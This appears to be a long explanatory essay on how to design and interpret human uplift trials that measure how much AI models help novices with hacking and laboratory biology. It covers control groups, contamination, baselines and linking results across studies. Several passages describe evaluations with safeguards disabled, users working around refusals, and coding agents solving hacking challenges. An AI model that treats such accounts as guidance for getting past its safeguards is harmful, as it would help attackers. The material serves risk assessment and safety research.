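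The study's weak point is that it ran the agent alone only once. If the agent could reach the internal systems by itself 65% of the time, as often as people with AI did, it would still fail a single attempt about one time in three. The study is therefore good evidence that this agent helped people, but weak evidence that it could not reach those systems alone. Twenty autonomous runs would have given stronger evidence on this point without requiring any recruitment. The result also applies to only one model, which the team picked partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised testing. A stronger model might succeed without human help. AI was not essential for the people either, since the highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without it.

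### Which quantity a risk assessment needs

Measured uplift is the right quantity if the participants in the trial use the AI about as well as an attacker would. If the participants make the AI's work worse, the figure is too low.

Suppose that novices answer 5% of a set of questions correctly without AI and 25% with it, while the AI alone answers 50% correctly. The uplift is 20 percentage points. But an attacker need not behave like the average participant. Anyone who accepted the AI's first answer every time would get 50% right, a gain of 45 points, without needing any skill. A company that reported only the 20-point uplift could conclude that its model fell below a threshold, even though an easy change in how people used the model would put it above.

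Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that every uplift study test the AI alone, as well as people alone and people with AI. Their synergy ratio is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. A ratio above 1 means that people with AI outperform both. The ratio is about 0.5 on the molecular biology questions in the table above. In the penetration-testing study, it is about 0.9 for the average score and more than 4 for reaching internal systems, but both figures are uncertain because they rely on a single autonomous run.

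When an AI can finish a task by itself, a sensible rule is to compare the score of people without AI to the score of people with AI or of AI alone, whichever is higher. The AI's solo performance also matters because one person can start many copies of an agent. A trial doesn't capture this, since it counts each participant once. The number of skilled people limits the number of attacks if the agent needs a skilled partner at every stage, but not if it can work alone.

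This rule can exaggerate the danger, because the AI in an "AI alone" condition has had human help. The questions in Zhang and colleagues' study came from benchmarks, whose writers had already identified the problem and described it clearly. A novice facing a real problem has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask. A fairer condition would give the AI only requests like those a novice would write. Researchers could take the first message from each assisted participant and submit it to the AI without any follow-up.

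The rule does not work for physical tasks. A chatbot cannot handle cells, and its answers are useful only if someone can carry them out. Hong and colleagues' trial showed that high benchmark scores need not carry over to the laboratory. For such work, the relevant measure is how well the person and the AI perform together. The AI's own score shows only that the information was available.

The AI's score when working alone can help judge how the risk might change. When assisted novices do much worse than the same AI alone, uplift could rise without any improvement in the model, because people learn when to trust it. Some of the difference may be permanent, particularly where people fail because they lack manual skill. A trial that measures both scores can at least show how much room there is for uplift to rise.

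### Estimating two abilities for each person

Group averages can't show whether the people who do best alone also do best with AI. That matters because researchers usually classify participants as novices or experts by what they can do alone. To find out, researchers need to estimate each person's ability both alone and with AI, and they need a fair way to compare answers to questions of unequal difficulty.

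Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind many large exams, was made for this kind of comparison. It places people and questions on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is about 73%. Each question's difficulty is estimated from how a large number of people do on it.

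Suppose two people each answer ten questions alone and ten different ones with AI. For simplicity, assume a question's difficulty on this scale is the same in both conditions.

| | Alone | Estimated ability alone | With AI | Estimated ability with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 of 10 (difficulty 0) | 0 | 7 of 10 (difficulty 1) | 1.85 |
| Ben | 7 of 10 (difficulty 0) | 0.85 | 7 of 10 (difficulty 0) | 0.85 |

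Both get seven right with AI, but Anna's questions were harder. On Ben's questions she could expect to get about 86% right. Ben is better alone but Anna is better with AI, which their equal raw scores with AI don't show. Ten answers are too few to estimate either person's ability with confidence, so in practice the software estimates everyone's abilities together and pulls extreme results towards the average.

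In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) used a more elaborate model of this kind to reanalyse answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The participants answered some questions alone and then others with one of two chatbots. A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted the answers clearly better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, so people who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but there were many exceptions. This figure is uncertain because most participants answered only three questions alone. Among those who answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64.

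AI also narrowed the differences between people, with the weakest gaining most. The choice of model mattered less than the models' separate scores would suggest. Working alone, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%, and people 55.5%. When people worked with the models, the gap between the two models shrank from 32 points to about six. A model's benchmark score could therefore be a poor guide to how much it helps someone, at least on questions where that person already knows a fair amount.

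Unlike most of the novices in the biology study, these people added something of their own. They did better with the AI than alone, even on questions that it could not answer by itself. Riedl and Weidmann contrast this with an older experiment in which 1,621 people received a fixed recommendation from an AI and couldn't discuss it. On every question that the AI got wrong, those who saw its advice did worse than people working alone. Being able to question the AI and ask it to try again may allow people to catch its mistakes.

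But the biology novices could question their chatbots too, and most still did worse than the best model. Prior knowledge is a likely explanation. Riedl and Weidmann's participants could answer more than half of the questions alone, and Yu and colleagues recruited people with experience of penetration testing, while the biology novices started from about 5%. People who know part of a subject can notice when an answer looks wrong and steer the AI elsewhere, while those who know almost none of it can do little except accept the answer or replace it with a worse one. The three studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but they suggest that the AI-alone score is most important in studies of complete novices, and that studies of trained people need a score for the person and the AI together.

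Skill with AI may also be partly separate from subject knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann had other AI models rate how far each person's messages took account of what information the chatbot had and what it could do. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but not reliably better alone. The ratings came from the same conversations that produced the answers, so they may reflect clear writing as much as insight into the AI. If the finding holds up, researchers who screen participants only for biology or hacking experience will unknowingly mix weak AI users with the strong ones a risk assessment most needs to identify.

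An uplift study could estimate each participant's ability both with and without AI by assigning many short tasks in each condition and varying which condition comes first, so that the effect of practice isn't mistaken for uplift. This design suits written questions and small programming exercises. It would be hard to use in an eight-week laboratory trial with five tasks, because a participant who had learned a technique with AI would still know it in the control condition.

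## Controlling the help each group receives

In a standardised test, everyone gets the same instructions, time and permitted materials, so that differences in scores come from the people rather than the conditions. Uplift researchers deliberately change the conditions by giving one group an AI system. They can interpret the result only if they know exactly what help each group had and kept everything else the same. "Half of the novices succeeded with AI" means little to a reader who doesn't know which model the novices used, whether it refused questions, how long they had or whether anyone had shown them how to use it.

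Schools have long given disabled pupils testing accommodations, such as extra time, a private room or having the text read aloud. Lovett, in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, describes these as changes to how a test is given that leave its content the same. Researchers have run many experiments on how accommodations affect scores, and the main design they use suits uplift studies well.

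### Comparing who gains from the same help

Reading a mathematics test aloud to a pupil with a reading disability should remove an obstacle unrelated to mathematics. If that is all it does, a pupil who reads well should gain little or nothing from it. This prediction is called the interaction hypothesis. Researchers test it with a two-by-two design in which pupils with and without a disability take the test with and without the help, which gives four average scores to compare.

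In one experiment with fourth-grade pupils, reading a mathematics test aloud raised the scores of those with disabilities by 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) and had no effect on the others' scores. Sireci, Li and Scarpati describe this and 37 other empirical studies in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, few with such clear results. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) lists 14 experimental entries on pupils with disabilities, of which six found the predicted interaction, six did not and two found it in part. Extra time often helps both groups. One pooled analysis found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations for pupils with disabilities and 0.30 for the rest.

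Sireci and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which both groups may gain but the group that needs the help should gain more. Lynn Fuchs, Douglas Fuchs and colleagues called this extra gain a "differential boost" and measured it for individual pupils. In a study of 373 children, they calculated how much each kind of help raised the scores of pupils without disabilities. A pupil with a learning disability qualified for that help only if they gained clearly more from it than pupils without disabilities did. Teachers' opinions were a poor substitute for this measurement, because teachers recommended help for more pupils than the scores justified.

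An uplift study can use the same design by giving the AI system to half of the novices and half of the experts. School researchers use the design to find out whether the help is fair, while uplift researchers would use it to find out which missing ability the AI replaces. They would learn most by comparing the gains on each step of a task.

| Who gains on a step | Likely meaning | Rival explanation |
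|---|---|---|
| Novices only | The AI supplies knowledge that experts already have | Experts were already near the top score |
| Both, about equally | The AI saves work that slows everyone down, such as searching | Markers reward the AI's polished style |
| Experts only | People need expertise to make use of the AI's answers | The step is too hard for novices even with good help |
| Neither | The AI adds nothing on this step | The step is too easy or too hard for everyone |

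An AI system that helps only novices could enable more people to attempt an attack, while one that helps only experts could make a smaller number of capable people more dangerous.

A trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute came close to this design. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people of different skill levels a set of practice hacking challenges, half of them with AI. On the easiest of three multi-stage attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Novices gained most on the opening questions. The researchers interpret this as AI helping them get started, through basic skills, motivation or both. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so they are only weak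 evidence that novices benefit more. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so completion rates on those attacks can't show who benefits.

Experts may also gain little because they have almost no room to improve. This problem has misled education researchers before. In a 1991 experiment on extra time, college students with learning disabilities improved their reading scores and other students did not, as the hypothesis predicted. But anyone who had finished within the normal 20 minutes couldn't use the extra time, so the other students' lack of improvement was weak evidence for the hypothesis. Similarly, if most of RAND's technical participants could complete the easiest attack unaided, their 5-point gain would understate how much AI can help them.

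The best remedy is to include some steps that unaided experts fail about half the time. Recording speed helps too, because experts who already succeed can still get faster. In the RAND trial, novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither figure was statistically significant, and both leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, their times would make AI look less useful.

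Even a clear interaction doesn't show whether the help replaced the skill being tested. The National Research Council gives the example of a spelling test in which pupils may ask for a dictionary. Suppose that pupils still learning English improve and native speakers don't. This result fits the interaction hypothesis, but looking up words is a different skill from spelling them. In an uplift study, novices could likewise improve on a written step by learning or by copying. The difference matters for predicting how well they will do on a later step that they have to carry out by hand.

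### Counting the hints that people need

Two people can fail the same task when one needed only a single hint and the other needed full instructions. In the 1980s, the American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed a way to tell such people apart. It is a form of dynamic assessment, in which the examiner helps during the test and observes how the learner responds.

Campione and Brown's method uses graduated prompts. A child tries a puzzle, such as continuing a series of letters. If the child gets stuck, the examiner gives hints from a fixed list, which starts with general advice and ends with the solution. The child's score is the number of hints needed, so lower is better. The examiner then sets new puzzles, some very similar to the first and some less so, and counts the hints again to see how well the child can apply what they have learned. Campione and Brown found that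 these counts helped predict children's later improvement, beyond what ordinary test scores predicted.

Uplift researchers could use hints to measure progress on tasks that almost nobody completes. Suppose only one person in twenty finishes a laboratory task without hints, whether or not they have AI, so the completion rates show no uplift. If the others need an average of two hints to finish with AI and five without it, the AI has replaced some of the help an expert would have given. That would be useful to know, because a real attacker might have an AI system and occasional access to someone with experience.

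In the Los Alamos pilot, a fixed list of hints would have let the researchers measure the help that experts improvised. They would need to record what each person achieved before the first hint, since every hint changes the task. Both groups should receive hints under the same rule, for example after an hour without progress, and preferably from a computer, because a human helper might be more generous to one group. Hint counts measure help only roughly, because the fourth hint may give away far more than the first. Researchers should use this method only on harmless tasks, because a complete list of hints amounts to a set of instructions.

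A separate list of hints could cover how to use the AI, without giving any information about the task itself. It might suggest uploading a photograph or asking a second model to check an answer. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. If these hints got participants past a step, that would show that the AI could have helped all along and that participants hadn't known how to get that help.

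### Specifying the AI treatment

Medical researchers who test a drug report the dose and how often patients took it. The equivalent for an uplift study is to describe the models, the software people used to access them, the safeguards, the training and the time allowed. Published trials have made very different choices on these points.

| Trial | AI system | Safeguards | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
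| Anthropic's weapon-planning trial (2025) | Claude | Removed | Up to two days |
| Active Site's laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Leading models from three developers | Classifiers off | 39 four-hour sessions |
| RAND's hacking trial (Aguirre and colleagues) | Chatbots from the same three developers | Half of the AI users met refusals | Eight hours |
| Yu and colleagues' network trial | One coding agent | Model chosen partly because it seldom refused | Eight hours |

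**Models and software.** RAND's follow-up to its trial shows how much the choice of model and software can matter. In the original trial, people with chatbots from 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The person running it used simple prompts that drew on no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and did little else except restart stuck processes.

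The follow-up changed both the models and the software, so it can't separate their effects. It also had no novice participants, and some novices might struggle to install the tool. Still, anyone who read only the first result in the summer of 2026 would have badly underestimated what AI could do for a novice. A trial that gives people only a chatbot doesn't measure the uplift they could get from the same model used as an agent.

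**Safeguards.** In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all the AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. Keeping safeguards on lets researchers estimate how much the product helps people with no special skill at getting round them, while turning them off gives a result closer to what the model could do for someone who stole it or defeated its filters. Researchers can study both with three groups: no AI, AI with safeguards and AI without them. If the uplift were 20 points without safeguards and 8 points with them, the safeguards would prevent 12 points of uplift for people like the participants.

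**Training.** Active Site gave all its participants a four-hour introduction to AI before randomly assigning them to groups. It covered writing prompts, working with images and documents, and dealing with false answers, using exercises only loosely related to biology. Because both groups took the course, it can't explain a difference between them. If only the AI group had taken it, the measured uplift would have combined the effects of the AI and the course.

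Four hours of training may not have been enough. The AI group's use varied from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). People who used the AI more were not reliably better at cell culture, but this is weak evidence about training, since people who are struggling may ask more questions. Hong and colleagues suggest longer and more frequent training in future trials. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a newcomer to AI might show little uplift at first but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some of the AI group to four hours of training and others to forty. If uplift rose sharply with training, results from lightly trained participants would be a poor guide to how much AI could help a practised user.

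**Time.** Both groups should have the same amount of time, but the limit can still affect the result. When time is short, an AI system that only saves time can look as though it gives people new abilities. In Active Site's trial, half of the AI group had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31 and half of the control group by about day 45, so a five-week trial might well have reported a larger gap than the actual eight-week trial did. In the 1991 reading experiment, the researcher recorded each student's score at the normal limit, without having told them that they could continue, and again when they finished. Uplift researchers could likewise record success at several points and report whether the control group was catching up.

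Active Site added new models as their developers released them. GPT-5 arrived about three-quarters of the way through the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Everyone in the AI group got them at the same time, so the comparison with the control group remained fair. But the result describes a changing collection of models over one summer and can't be attributed to any one of them. Although this suits a study of what novices can do with the best AI available, a company deciding whether to release a particular model needs a trial in which that model stays fixed.

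Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. While designing a hacking study, a researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, though its name hadn't changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Developers can prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version for the length of a study. Without this guarantee, researchers can send the model the same harmless test requests every day and look for changes in its answers. They should also record the exact version behind each reply, if the developer discloses it.

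### When control participants use AI anyway

Unlike control patients in a drug trial, who usually can't get the drug, control participants in an uplift study can often open a chatbot on a phone. They may be tempted to, especially if the researchers pay for success. Paskov and colleagues call such use contamination and distinguish it from spillover, in which control participants pick up the AI's advice from other people.

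Active Site took unusually thorough precautions. Participants worked on laptops and phones supplied by the study, and the control group's firewalls blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The team also blocked email and messaging, because human advisers could have helped participants too. People could read online forums but not post in them. The two groups worked in separate spaces, and software tracked what people did on the devices. The team also forbade control participants to use AI for the study at home, but had no technical way to enforce this.

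In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 control participants said they had never used AI during the study. Two said they had used it once, two said they had used it occasionally, and the other seven did not answer. Some people probably won't admit to breaking the rules, so researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants could confess without penalty. This would work best after everyone had been paid.

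The same interviewees suggested removing people who had broken the rules, but this can introduce a new bias. If the most determined control participants are the ones who cheat, removing them leaves a weaker control group and exaggerates the uplift. If people cheat because they are struggling, removing them has the opposite effect. A safer approach is to keep everyone in their original group for the main analysis and then correct for the contamination, using this formula:

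measured effect = true effect × (share of treatment group using AI − share of control group using AI)

Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 30% to 50%, a true effect of 20 points. Everyone in the treatment group uses it, but so do 30% of the control group. The control group's success rate is then 36%, because 70% of its members succeed at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one. The measured effect is 50 − 36 = 14 points, which is 20 × (1 − 0.3). If a tenth of the treatment group never used the AI, the measured effect would fall further, to 12 points.

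To recover the true effect, researchers divide the measured effect by the difference in usage, so 14 / 0.7 gives 20. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, from 7 points either way to 10, so the correction can't turn an inconclusive trial into a conclusive one. The correction also assumes that being assigned to a group affects people's scores only through their use of AI, which would be false if control participants gave up out of disappointment. It treats use as all or nothing, although one question to a chatbot may help very little or may solve the hardest step. If AI helps some people more than others, the corrected figure applies only to those whose use depended on which group they were in.

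Contamination probably explains very little of Active Site's result. In the treatment group, 75 of 77 people used the AI, as did at least four of the 76 controls. Correcting for this raises the gap in cell culture from 13.6 points to just under 15. If all seven people who gave no answer had also used AI, the gap would be about 16. On the main outcome, the AI group did slightly worse, and the correction can't reverse that because it only divides the gap by a positive number.

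The formula can't correct for spillover. If someone in the treatment group passes on a useful tip, control participants may improve without using AI, so their recorded usage stays at zero. Keeping the groups apart, as Active Site did, is the main protection.

### Improvement from practice alone

People usually do better the second time they take a test, because they know what to expect and remember some of what they did. A study that tests people first without AI and then with it still needs a control group to separate this retest effect from the effect of the AI.

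Sireci and colleagues describe a study in which students with learning disabilities took the SAT once in the normal time and later with extra time, and gained an average of 38 points in mathematics. Students without disabilities who took it twice in the normal time gained 12, so almost a third of the apparent benefit of extra time could have come from retaking the test. The comparison is rough because only one group had learning disabilities.

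A smaller experiment on reading aloud avoided this weakness. After 77 fourth-grade pupils without disabilities took a mathematics test, the researcher randomly assigned some to hear it read aloud the second time and others to repeat it in the ordinary way. Scores rose by 7.6 points with reading aloud and by 2.3 points without it, so reading aloud itself added about 5.3 points. Pupils with reading disabilities took the read-aloud test first and scored 19.6 points higher on it than on the later, unaided test. Practice would have raised their unaided score, so the true benefit was probably larger.

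An uplift study that tests people before and after needs the same kind of comparison group. Suppose novices solve 20% of a set of problems without AI and, a week later, 45% of a similar set with AI. If another randomly chosen group works without AI both times and improves from 20% to 32%, the uplift is 13 points, not 25.

Another solution is to have half of the participants use AI first and the other half use it second, as Amazon did in a crossover trial. Practice then benefits both conditions equally, provided that people learn as much from working with AI as from working without it. They may not, since pupils in the Turkish school experiment who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam than those who had practised without one. If participants learn less while using AI, those who use it first will do worse in their unaided turn than they otherwise would have, and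 the crossover will exaggerate the uplift. If the AI teaches them a lasting skill, the crossover will understate the uplift. Researchers can check for either error by comparing the two groups on the first task alone, before anyone has switched, although that comparison uses only half of the data.

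## Choosing what to compare against

Paskov and colleagues reserve the term "control condition" for the comparison inside a study and use "baseline" for a reference point across studies or over time. In Active Site's laboratory trial, 6.6% of the control group, who had the internet but no AI, completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the treatment group. Later researchers can also use the 6.6% as a baseline for judging new models. According to the METR post on the trial, novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement until the trial helped to establish it.

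A company can easily use one baseline in its trial and another in its threshold. For example, it might give the control group today's search engines, then judge the result against a threshold that refers to an earlier year's tools. Random assignment makes the comparison within the trial fair, but not the comparison with the earlier year, because researchers can't randomly assign people to the past.

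Control conditions vary widely. Some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed limited the control group to basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to those older tools.

### Better than others, or good enough

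Specialists in testing call a result norm-referenced if it compares people with each other, and criterion-referenced if it compares a person with a fixed standard. Winning a race is a norm-referenced result, because a runner can win in a slow time if everyone else is slower. A trainee lifeguard's swimming test is criterion-referenced, because the trainee has to swim a set distance in a set time, however well the other trainees do.

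Uplift compares groups, so by itself it can't show whether anyone is good enough to do the task. A model that raised novices' success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would increase it fivefold, but almost everyone would still be unable to do the work. A high success rate with AI doesn't have to mean large uplift, either. In Active Site's trial, most novices with AI succeeded at cell culture, but so did more than half of those without it.

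OpenAI combines the two kinds of judgement in its High threshold for biology. The model must give novices meaningful help beyond what they could get elsewhere, and that help must enable them to create a known threat. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity mostly describes what a model can do without human help, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Checking this does not require a control group. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

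### Seven comparisons for one result

Suppose 40% of novices with a new AI model and the internet complete a harmless laboratory project. The uplift depends on which comparison group's success rate the researchers subtract from that 40%. The figures below are invented.

| Comparison | Success rate | Difference (points) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with no tools | 2% | +38 | How much do the internet and AI together add to what people know? |
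| Novices with internet search only | 15% | +25 | How much does AI add to what people can look up? |
| Novices with the tools of 2021 | 12% | +28 | How much have new tools added since 2021? |
| Novices with the previous model | 35% | +5 | How much does this release add? |
| Novices with a freely downloadable model | 31% | +9 | How much does this model add to what nobody can now withdraw? |
| Novices with a human tutor | 48% | −8 | Can the model replace an expert adviser? |
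| Experts working unaided | 80% | −40 | Does the model bring novices up to a professional standard? |

A control group with no tools makes sense in an exam that tests what pupils remember. In a misuse study it exaggerates the danger, because the AI's measured effect then includes everything people could have found with a search engine. An internet-only group avoids this error and is the usual choice, but the meaning of "internet only" changes over time. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and even if researchers block these, a chatbot may have written some of the pages underneath.

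OpenAI avoids that drift by fixing a baseline year. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, defines help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI repeated the wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws. The definition may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, although it still applied the existing version to Astra two weeks later. OpenAI uses a different year for AI that speeds up AI research, comparing its researchers' output with a 2024 baseline.

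Comparing each new model with the tools of a fixed year, such as 2021, measures the total increase in uplift since then, however many models were released in between. But researchers can only approximate the conditions of 2021. They can block chatbots and restrict searches to old pages, but participants may have learned their biology from a chatbot or lost the habit of searching without one. The comparison also becomes less useful for release decisions as better models become available, because a new model can show large uplift over the tools of 2021 without adding much to the risk from existing models.

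The previous model and the freely downloadable model are better comparisons for deciding whether to release a new model. If attackers can already download something nearly as good, withholding the new model protects people less. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify a release because its model is only slightly better than what is already free, and the baseline rises each time without anyone judging the total increase. Comparing against a downloadable model can also overstate what attackers already have, because running a large model takes equipment and some skill. A fair test would have the control group set the model up themselves.

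A human tutor is an expensive but informative control condition. In its governance framework, OpenAI gives information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts" as an example of help at the tier that contains the 2021 baseline. Even an AI that only equalled a tutor would be a serious finding, because most would-be attackers have no tutor, since an expert would probably refuse or report them, while one AI system can advise thousands of people at once. Researchers could therefore easily misread the table, where the AI does slightly worse than a tutor, as reassuring.

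Unaided experts provide a rough standard of competence, but comparing novices with them can overstate or understate the novices' ability. On the virology test in Zhang and colleagues' biology study, a novice could beat the average expert and still get most of the questions wrong. A novice could also do much worse than an expert on an easier task and still be good enough to succeed.

No single comparison is right for every decision. A trial that has already recruited its treatment group can include several control groups, and researchers can also compare its results with published expert scores. A company that reports only one comparison should choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could describe the model in the table as adding anywhere from 0 to 38 points.

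### How small increases add up

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called the danger of a moving baseline the "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly getting hotter. If a company compares each new model with the last one and strengthens its safeguards when novices' success rate has risen by at least five percentage points, a series of smaller rises could add up to a large one without triggering a response.

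| Novices' tools | Success rate | Gain over the previous row | Gain over internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Model 2 | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Model 3 | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Model 4 | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Model 5 | 25% | 4 points | 20 points |

No model triggers the rule, yet novices with the fifth model are five times as likely to succeed as novices with only the internet. The second model would already have triggered the rule if it had been measured against the fixed internet-only baseline.

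In practice the company wouldn't even see the steady four-point gains. With 75 people in each group, about the size of Active Site's groups, each comparison would have a margin of error between 8 and 13 points. Each trial would probably show no significant difference. Adding up the five results wouldn't help much, because their errors accumulate too. The total would be 20 points with a margin of about 25. A single trial comparing the fifth model directly with the internet would have a margin of about 11 points, and would very probably detect the increase.

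A long chain of comparisons is a poor substitute for one direct comparison with a fixed baseline, even when each comparison in the chain is sound. But as Paskov and colleagues point out, an old baseline may no longer describe what people can actually get. A company could use the fixed baseline to judge how much risk has built up, and the current alternatives to judge how much one more release would add.

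### Putting different studies on one scale

Companies can't repeat a human trial whenever a model comes out, so they will often have to compare results from different studies. Testing organisations have the same problem each time they write a new version of an exam. If the average mark rises, the candidates may be better or the questions easier. Equating is a statistical adjustment that gives marks on different versions the same meaning. Linking is a looser term for placing results from different tests on a common scale.

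One way to compare results from two versions of a test is to include some of the same questions in both. In an uplift study, these would be anchor tasks. Suppose 30% of control participants succeed at a set of tasks in 2027, and 45% succeed at a newer set in 2029. Both studies also include the same few anchor tasks. If the two control groups do equally well on the anchors, the newer tasks are probably easier. If the 2029 group does much better on the anchors, the participants or their ordinary tools have improved.

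Another way is to give both versions to the same people, or to give each version to a randomly chosen half of one group. An uplift study could similarly give some participants the new model and others the model from the previous study, with the same tasks for everyone. Any difference then comes from the models and not from people's growing skill with AI. The METR post suggests this would be fairly cheap, because most of the cost of a trial is fixed and adding a model is straightforward once people are in the laboratory. The study would still need enough participants for a third group, and the old model has to be available in its original form. A downloadable model would be a good choice, since no company can withdraw or change researchers' saved copies.

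American testing officials learned in the 1980s that changing a test can make its results hard to compare across years. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track changes in performance over time. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) described a substantial apparent fall in reading performance among 9- and 17-year-olds between 1984 and 1986, while 13-year-olds improved slightly. They ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control, but they could not rule out an effect from changes to the test itself or estimate that effect from their data.

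The government appointed a panel of experts, and most of them blamed the test, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more questions about their background. The panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker readers most, since the gap between high and low scores had widened. It also suspected the 1984 scores had been unusually high. But Jeanne Chall, a reading specialist at Harvard, thought the decline was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics.

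More analysis of the old results could not settle the argument, so in 1988 NAEP gave some pupils the 1984 version of the test and others the 1986 version to estimate the effect of the changes. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) concluded that most of the fall had probably come from asking the old questions in a new context. After correction, scores still fell slightly in 1986 at all three ages, then recovered in 1988. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) noted that the researchers did not fully understand even these corrected results. They advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

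Keeping the questions the same was therefore not enough. An anchor task in an uplift study needs the same instructions, time limit, equipment and place in the schedule in every trial. If cell culture came in the second week of one trial and the sixth week of the next, participants in the later trial would have had more practice before reaching it. A small change like this could easily produce a difference as large as the four-point gains in the table above.

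Some tasks will have to change, because old ones become too easy or stop resembling the threat. Zwick and colleagues recommended that new questions appear in two consecutive assessments before being used to measure long-term trends. Uplift researchers could introduce harder tasks in the same way, running them beside the old ones for two rounds. NAEP has kept a long-term trend test, which allows comparisons back to the early 1970s, alongside a main test with its own scale. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, acknowledges that the two trends don't quite match where they overlap. So even a study with careful anchors measures progress on particular tasks, and other tasks may give a different rate.

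### RAND's tasks, eight months later

RAND's study of practice hacking challenges shows how useful it can be to reuse tasks unchanged. Almost no one in the original trial solved the harder challenges, but in the re-test by Sperisen and colleagues, AI agents solved each of them in under an hour.

The re-test with an agent in spring 2026 rules out one possible explanation for the earlier failures, that the challenges were broken or impossible. It doesn't show that the original trial was wrong, because that trial measured what people achieved with chatbots in the summer of 2025.

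The re-test also does not measure uplift, but it allows a reasonable guess. If novices without AI are still as unlikely to solve the harder challenges as they were in 2025, and if novices can install the agent and use it as the researchers did, then the uplift on those challenges is now close to 100 percentage points. A small trial could test both conditions. The guess is possible only because the re-test used the anchor tasks. If the agent had solved a new set of challenges instead, we could not tell whether the new set was easier.

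If the August 2025 models are still available, running them in the same agent software would help separate the effect of better models from the effect of the software. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model benefit from progress that a different model had already made on the target system. This is an important finding about attacks, but it is a problem for an anchor task because the later model faced an easier challenge. Researchers need to restore the target to its original state before each attempt.

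These challenges can no longer track further progress, because a system that solves all of them can't score higher, however much it improves. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who detect and respond to attacks. Such tests would be more realistic, but the scores would depend on the defenders' skill, so researchers would have to keep that constant too.

### When people will not work without AI

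All these methods assume that researchers can find people willing to work without AI. METR, which also studies whether AI makes programmers faster, has found this increasingly difficult. In its first experiment in early 2025, experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. Fortune reported that the 16 developers had expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

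METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first one, and their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, compared with 4% less for the new recruits. Both margins of error included zero, but METR (2026) considered selection bias a more serious problem. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

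Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours unaided. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three, for an average saving of 34%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable.

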